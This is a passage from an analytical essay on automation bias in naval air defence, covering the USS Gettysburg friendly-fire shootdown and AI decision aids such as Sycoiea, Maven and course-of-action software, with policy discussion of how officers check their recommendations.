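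In early 2025, Station HYPO had published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, in which Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account of who knew what. Relying on unnamed sources, he wrote that a *Gettysburg* operator had received a friendly Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. When the jet reappeared, the team took it for a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer added that a woman on the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly but did not insist.

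The investigation supports the technical background to this story, including the faults and the reduced radar coverage. Published accounts of the investigation do not confirm that the two operators had identified the jet. If they had, the correct identification was available aboard the cruiser but did not get from one console to another.

### Whether software recommended the shots

The published findings do not suggest that an automated recommendation led the captain to fire. Aegis can identify threatening tracks and prompt the crew to engage them. No account of the investigation mentions such a prompt, but the released version has gaps, so one cannot be ruled out. Investigators treated the engagement as the captain's own decision and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also judged that he had low situation awareness and that his team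 could not help him regain it.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of what the ship's equipment displayed. According to Air Force Times, investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

The system failed to flag two aircraft as friendly, and the crew acted because of it. This is an awkward fit for the usual definition of automation bias, which covers following wrong advice and failing to act because there was no alarm. The crew did act, and the label "unknown" accurately described what the system had established.

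### What a missing reply is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much depended on knowing whether the IFF system was working. Suppose 20 similar-looking contacts approach a ship during one night, and 18 are returning jets and 2 are missiles. A missile never gives a friendly reply.

| IFF condition | Jets that seem not to reply | Missiles that do not reply | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
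|---|---|---|---|
| Working: misses 2% of jets | 0.36 on average | 2 | 85% |
| Faulty: misses 50% of jets | 9 | 2 | 18% |

An officer looking at one silent contact sees the same thing in both rows. If the system is working, firing might be defensible when no better evidence is available. If it is faulty, the contact is more than four times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. The officer therefore needs to know which row applies, and the watch team on the *Gettysburg* wrongly assumed that the system was working.

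Intermittent faults are harder to notice than a complete breakdown because each correct reply on the display gives the operator a reason to think the system has recovered. The submarine students who coped with a shutdown knew the automation was off, whereas the cruiser's operators still saw IFF data, though some of it was missing or old.

When several systems all fail to identify an aircraft as friendly, they can seem to confirm one another independently even if they failed together. If IFF, Link 16 and the electronic warfare display each missed one friendly aircraft in ten, independently, all three would miss the same aircraft only once in a thousand times. An officer could then reasonably treat as hostile a contact that none of them identified as friendly. Eyer claims, however, that one program, the command and decision software of Aegis, was holding up messages from all three. If so, the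 lack of a friendly identification from all three was little more evidence than the lack of one from a single source.

He also describes a safeguard that depends on the same signal. Before a missile leaves the ship, Aegis automatically challenges the target by IFF and will not fire if it gets a friendly Mode 5 reply. If that reply is lost or doesn't reach the right program, the crew sees what it would see with a hostile target, and the safeguard does not stop the missile. Requiring some positive sign of hostility before launch would avoid this, but it would also delay a shot at an enemy missile.

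A display could show how well IFF is working. If Link 16 gives the positions of five friendly aircraft and only two are answering IFF, a line reading "2 of 5 replying" would warn a new watch team at once. Nobody appears to have tested such a line on naval officers, and it would not have helped during the hours when Link 16 was also down. A written list of known faults at the change of watch would not depend on either system. Part of the problem on the *Gettysburg* was that people aboard knew IFF kept failing but did not properly report it up the chain of command.

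After the shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF software problem extended beyond cruisers. Officials told TWZ and other outlets that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. The repairs should make this failure less likely to recur, but they cannot by themselves alert a watch team to a new failure.

### A wrong classification and a lost identification

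Both crews ended by firing at friendly aircraft under the impression that they were missiles, but the automation contributed in different ways.

| | Patriot, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the automation | Running, with a wrong classification | Partly failed, and the watch team did not know |
| What the operators saw | A track labelled as a missile | A track labelled "unknown" |
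| Who decided it was a missile | The software | The crew |
| What the operators relied on | The system's judgement | The system's ability to recognise friends |
| Question that might have exposed the error | Is this track behaving like a missile? | Is our IFF working, and have all our jets landed? |

Remedies for wrong advice, such as explanations and confidence figures, would have done little for the *Gettysburg*, because the cruiser's crew seem to have received no recommendation. An officer who rejected every recommendation from an aid could still lose an aircraft in this way. The failure came earlier, in gathering information, where automation is so routine that people may not think of themselves as relying on it.

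Training with equipment failures could help in both cases, but each crew would need to practise a different failure. Patriot crews needed to see the system misclassify an aircraft without indicating any uncertainty. That might have made them more careful, as an early wrong diagnosis did for Manzey's students. A cruiser's crew needs exercises in which IFF replies disappear for some aircraft without warning, preferably just after a change of watch, because a crew told at the start that IFF is out of action doesn't practise noticing the loss.

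### Whether Aegis crews are less prone to automation bias

The Gettysburg shootdown weakens the contrast that Kahn and colleagues drew between the two services. Even if Navy training made crews sceptical of Aegis, this crew still assumed that a system with a record of failures was working. Leaving the decision to people protects them from accepting a machine's choice of target, but they still depend on machines for the facts, and having the decision may make them feel more in control than they are.

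The investigation strengthens part of the 2024 argument by Kahn and colleagues. They claimed that organisations shape how people use automation, and most of the causes that investigators named were organisational. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of training together, forceful backup and cohesion in the group. Kahn and colleagues also warned that a preference for human decisions would not remove every risk, but they did not anticipate over-reliance on the machine in the Navy, which they had used as their example of the opposite tendency.

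Their contrast between the services could still hold, because the *Gettysburg* was one ship on one night. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023 and that more than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the fighting. One friendly aircraft shot down in such a long campaign might show that the Navy's approach usually works, but that depends on how many friendly aircraft came close enough to ships under attack to be at risk. A fair comparison of the two services would also need the same figure for Patriot in 2003.

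Better attitudes on the watch could have achieved only so much. Investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him. He left the ship in January 2025, and The Washington Times notes that the released report does not say whether he was dismissed for cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, took some of the blame in his comments on the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk from the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency, and that a proper assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions.

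## AI recommendations in the US and British navies, 2021 to 2026

While the US Navy was correcting the Aegis faults behind the *Gettysburg* shootdown, it was also buying software that automates more of the identifying and planning. The Royal Navy had tried such software at sea in 2021. Most public information about these aids comes from the navies, the companies that build them, or reporters quoting unnamed officials. It describes in some detail what the aids are for but includes very few measurements of how officers use them.

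### British aids for missile defence

In May 2021 the destroyer HMS *Dragon* and the frigate HMS *Lancaster* carried two AI applications during Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO exercise with live missiles off Scotland and Norway. Startle, made by Roke, gives alerts and recommendations to sailors monitoring the tracks around the ship. Sycoiea, made by CGI, then identifies the nearest threat and advises which weapon to use against it, according to the British government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* (2021).

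The exercise included missiles that skim the sea at twice the speed of sound. Such a missile covers 15 nautical miles in about 40 seconds, so a team may not have time to finish discussing which weapon to use. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that Sycoiea lets a team identify missiles and choose weapons faster than "even the most experienced operator". It quotes Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of the *Lancaster*, who said he identified threats more quickly than usual and even managed to "outwit the operations room". Neither page gives a reaction time, the number of runs or the number of wrong recommendations.

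Brooks's remark is some evidence that the alerts help an operator who is looking for missiles. But the crews knew that missiles were coming, and a sailor who accepted every alert would probably have done well, so the exercise could not show much about misuse. A test of misuse would need airliners and friendly jets among the targets, and an aid that sometimes labelled one of them a missile.

The trial's organisers had a more modest aim. In *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, Scott calls it an operational experiment. Alasdair Gilchrist, the programme manager at the government's defence laboratory, said the achievement was getting AI that worked in the laboratory onto ships and into sailors' hands. The applications had to work alongside the ships' existing radars and combat systems, so this was an engineering achievement even without figures on the operators.

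### Ship recognition on five American destroyers

In October 2026 the US Navy gave Applied Intuition a production contract to install an Intelligent Perception System on five destroyers. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that the system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. Watchstanders on the bridge see markings over the picture and an alert when a vessel is on a dangerous course. The combat information centre receives the detected vessels, their classifications and their predicted movements.

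The system therefore classifies and warns, but it does not recommend a manoeuvre or a shot. On a clear day, sailors can check its output more easily than an IFF reply, because they can look at the ship themselves and see within minutes whether it followed the predicted course. In fog they lose that check, and the cameras also lose much of their picture. The software gives no alert for a vessel it misses, and Chen's submarine experiments suggest that operators who rely on automated analysis look at the contacts less themselves.

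Under the contract, Applied Intuition can send new versions of the software to a ship at sea. A crew may spend four months learning that the program confuses fishing boats with patrol craft in poor light, then receive an update that fixes this but introduces a different weakness. The crew's trust would then be based on how the old version performed. Testing each new version on stored recordings with known answers, and telling the crew what changed, would reduce this problem.

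The system also writes machine-readable records of surface contacts, which reduces the need to copy out paper logs by hand. But a handwritten log is a person's own observation and may include a boat that the cameras missed. The machine-readable records could become more useful than paper if they also kept each correction a sailor made to a classification. Naval Today's account, which draws largely on the company, mentions no such feature. Its only figure about performance is the thousands of hours of data that an earlier prototype collected to train the models, which does not measure accuracy.

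### Courses of action for fleet commanders

The US Navy is putting AI into its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters from which fleet commanders direct operations. DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers* (2025) reports that the Navy asked companies for suitable applications in May 2025. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner listed three uses as already active: data aggregation, which condenses large amounts of information for analysts; course-of-action generation, which models possible responses to an enemy's moves; and automated exchanges between machines.

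Only a recommendation gives a commander something to accept or reject. A summary can still determine the commander's decision by leaving out a fact, and an automated exchange may start a series of events that nobody has approved individually.

It is unclear how widely the centres use these tools. On the same day as BryerJoyner's remarks, Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, whose command trains and equips the centres, predicted that AI will "recommend optimal courses of action" (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). Earlier in the year he had said, more tentatively, that there is "probably some AI to be done" in planning (GovCIO Media & Research, *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual*). Perhaps a few of the ten fleet centres have working tools and the rest do not. The claim that the recommendations will be optimal is only a prediction,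 since neither admiral compared plans made with the software to plans made without it.

BryerJoyner's top priorities include reducing hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, she wants commanders to remain part of every decision and staff to understand how the software develops its recommendations, so they can compare them with the mission and planning assumptions.

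### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, the decision aid that US forces have used most heavily in combat, is not a naval system. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone footage, and its main contractor is Palantir. US Central Command used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It lays satellite images, sensor data and intelligence over a map. When an officer selects a possible target, the software compares the available forces and presents options for attacking it, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Staff could also question it in ordinary language through Claude, Anthropic's language model.

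Maven detects and ranks possible targets and makes recommendations. Before the war, Maven and Claude together produced hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Washington Post and cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The software also assesses the results of strikes.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target because many people worked in parallel and staffs had prepared some targets in advance. Seven people working around the clock could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a day at ten minutes each, and 42 could have done so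 at an hour each. The strike counts do not show how thorough the reviews were, and the number of reviewers, the time they spent and the number of proposals they rejected are not public.

Kahn and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which an Army corps with Maven and 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. The comparison does not show whether the smaller team caught wrong targets as often, and with so few people there would be far fewer chances for someone to object.

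Officials and critics also measure success in the war differently. In NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026), a Central Command spokesman said that AI tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly done what their programmers intended and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, argued that leaders had mistaken the speed and number of strikes for progress towards victory. Even a correctly identified target can be a bad recommendation if destroying it does not help win the war.

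There is little evidence on how military AI affects civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early uses in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose there after its introduction, but the intensity of a campaign changes for many reasons, so the rise alone cannot show that the software caused it. NDTV reports that the first six days of strikes in Iran killed more than 1,000 people, including children at a girls' school in Minab. An investigator would need records of both the recommendations and the decisions to establish whether software proposed that target and whether anyone questioned it.

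### What a record of rejections would need

The table compares the four cases. "None described" means that the official statements and press reports do not mention such a feature, although the systems may have one.

| Aid | What it does | Reasons or confidence shown | Record of rejected advice | Published test with operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startle and Sycoiea | Alerts, ranks threats, recommends a weapon | None described | None described | One sailor's remark |
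| Intelligent Perception System | Classifies vessels, predicts movements, warns of collisions | The camera picture; no confidence figure described | None described | None |
| AI in Maritime Operations Centers | Summarises data, proposes courses of action | An admiral's requirement that staff understand the advice | None described | None |
| Maven | Detects and ranks targets, proposes ways to attack them | Answers to questions in ordinary language | None described | Counts of targets and staff, no error rates |

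The fourth column matters most for learning about reliance. To calculate a hit rate and a correct rejection rate, a navy has to store what the aid advised, what the officer did and what the contact turned out to be. A computer can easily save the first two, and the *Vincennes*'s tapes recorded most operators' button presses in 1988. The third requires investigating at least a sample of cases. If the navy stores only the first two and uses officers' rejections to retrain the software, the software will learn which advice officers tend to reject, even when that advice is good.

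### A scored track and a written plan

Plans from course-of-action software are harder to examine when a language model writes them. An officer can break down a points total like the one in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, but a plan written in paragraphs has no such total. A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, and the probabilities it uses to choose words don't measure a plan's chance of success, such as whether a convoy will arrive.

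Designers can produce a confidence figure in two ways, and each has a weakness. They can prompt the model for a confidence rating, but the same process that generated the recommendation also generates the rating. Or they can run the model 20 times and count how many of the plans agree. If 17 of the 20 plans send the destroyers ahead of the tankers, the model is consistent, but all 17 may depend on the same outdated estimate of the enemy's missile range.

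Either figure would need checking against results, which is possible for aircraft but very difficult for plans. A program that labels 100 aircraft "90 per cent certain" should identify about 90 of them correctly, and most aircraft are eventually identified. A commander carries out only one plan, so nobody learns how the others would have gone, and even the chosen plan may succeed by luck. The accept-or-reject scores in the student experiments therefore do not apply directly to plans. An experimenter could still plant a definite error, such as a ship that lacks the fuel for its part in the plan, and count how many staff officers find it.

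Fluent writing makes such an error harder to notice. A language model writes as smoothly about a port it has invented as about a real one, while a tired lieutenant's draft often shows where the writer ran out of time. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that current AI errors often look plausible rather than like failures. Marusich and colleagues' tests of persuasive explanations also showed that good prose is not a sign of good advice.

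The most serious difference is that the model may leave out a plan entirely. Suppose a fleet staff has to get a damaged tanker out of a strait within range of shore-based missiles. The model offers three plans: escort the tanker with two destroyers, attack the launchers first, or wait for aircraft from a carrier. A neutral country has just agreed to let the tanker through its own waters, but nobody has entered the agreement in the database. The commander may examine all three plans carefully, choose the best one, and still miss the safest route. Commanders can still find a track on the map when a program ranks it last or dims it, but nothing on the screen shows them that a plan is missing.

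Human staffs miss options too, and a tired staff may think of only one or two. Software that lists several in a minute could give a commander more to choose from. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, credits an experimental system called COA-GPT with producing more options faster and with less mental effort for the staff. He also warns against relying too much on numerical measures and the algorithm's output. An experiment could test which effect is larger by comparing the plans staffs consider with and without the software, and with its list arriving before or after their own.

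The simplest precaution would be to have the staff write down its own options before seeing the software's. Answering first reduced over-reliance in the medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, and the delay should matter less to a fleet staff, which usually has more time than a watch officer. The staff should also ask the software to list its assumptions, as the TADMUS display did for each hypothesis, because an assumption such as "no passage through neutral waters" is easier to question when it is listed than when the plan just leaves out those routes.

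### The Navy's strategy and the case for speed

In July 2026 the Department of the Navy, which oversees the Navy and the Marine Corps, announced its Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* quotes the strategy's call for a "wartime footing" on which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* explains that the department took this judgement from the wider Pentagon strategy.

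"Alignment" could mean two things here. In AI research it means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended, and The Decoder reads the sentence that way. In an office it means that departments agree with one another. The passage deals with risk assessments and organisational hurdles, so its drafters may have had the second meaning at least partly in mind. The difference would matter to an officer who has to apply the sentence to a faulty classifier.

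The strategy bases its case for speed on recent fighting. Acting Secretary Hung Cao writes in the foreword that the fleet has this year beaten off hundreds of drones and missiles launched by Iran and the groups it backs, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). An enemy who changes tactics every few weeks will get past software that takes a year to update. According to the strategy, the side that learns faster will dominate a long war. Much of the delay it aims to remove is paperwork. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the complaint that data could not reach the front in time if people had to read classification guides before sharing it. Automating the classification step takes no judgement away from a tactical action officer.

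Other measures in the strategy are more relevant to the combat information centre. The strategy calls for language models and AI agents that run aboard warships even when the enemy jams communications, and for sailors to build their own applications on them. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that it will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". The first deadlines fall in the last quarter of 2026, when the department plans to start deploying generative AI on ships and, according to MeriTalk, to introduce at least five mission-relevant AI capabilities.

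Its main measure of success is "mean time to effect", the time from collecting new data to a military response or adaptation. This is a sensible way to find out why a software correction took six months. Applied to individual recommendations, it would reward staff for accepting them unread, because checking takes time and a wrong strike would still count as an effect. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that the service also judges investments by cost and operational effectiveness. Time saved is much easier to measure, however. The Decoder repeats a report that one Navy program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, but that doesn't show whether the ten-minute plans are as good as the others.

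### The case for training, and a former officer's demands

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel who use or approve military AI. Under provision G, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the training should enable them to understand what the systems can and cannot do, judge their use in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The reasoning is that officers need to know where an aid fails in order to have grounds for doubting it.

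That does not contradict the Navy's strategy, which includes its own training plan, though its main workforce target is to double the number of data scientists and engineers by 2029. The provision instead calls for training the person who approves the recommendation. But understanding may not be enough. In the West Point experiment, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, while students in Manzey's research became more careful after watching an aid fail. A navy could meet the provision with a lecture that has little effect.

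*What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, by the retired naval officer John Babick, argues that an executive officer (XO), a ship's second-in-command, should require AI that runs entirely on the ship, because satellite links fail and transmitting can reveal the ship's position. The strategy makes the same argument. Babick also wants the AI to show its reasoning, source data and uncertainty, to reduce the crew's workload measurably, and to fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". The last requirement is relevant to the *Gettysburg*, whose watch team saw no sign that IFF had become unreliable.

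He worries more that a crew will forget how to work without the aid. He writes that satellite navigation eroded sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation, and that AI could erode more skills, faster. He therefore wants the executive officer to ask, before accepting a tool, what manual process exists if it fails, whether the watch can work without it, and whether the crew's knowledge has "migrated into the tool". A tool that passes can make the ship better, and losing it would leave the ship no worse than before.

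He also expects a model trained on peacetime steaming to go wrong in combat, when the crew drives the ship's machinery harder. A threat classifier trained on routine traffic would have the same problem. Most of the uses he recommends, such as sorting maintenance faults, summarising logs, finding the right page of a damage-control manual and helping sailors study, have little to do with threat evaluation. For procedures, he wants the software to draw only on approved documents and never write new doctrine, which would rule out much of what course-of-action software does.

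Babick works for EdgeRunner and has experience putting AI on ships' own hardware, so his demand for local systems suits his line of work, but the operational reasons for such systems are valid regardless. His demand for transparent reasoning has less support, because in the student experiments explanations helped people accept good advice more than they helped them reject bad advice.

If the department really pushes risk decisions down to the lowest level, as the strategy proposes, an executive officer may have to decide whether the watch should use a new aid. Babick would have the same officer switch the aid off during drills to see whether the crew copes without it. An error rate from tests with sailors would also help. The Navy could collect one and still move quickly by running the aid for a month without showing the watch its recommendations, then comparing them with the watch's own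 decisions.
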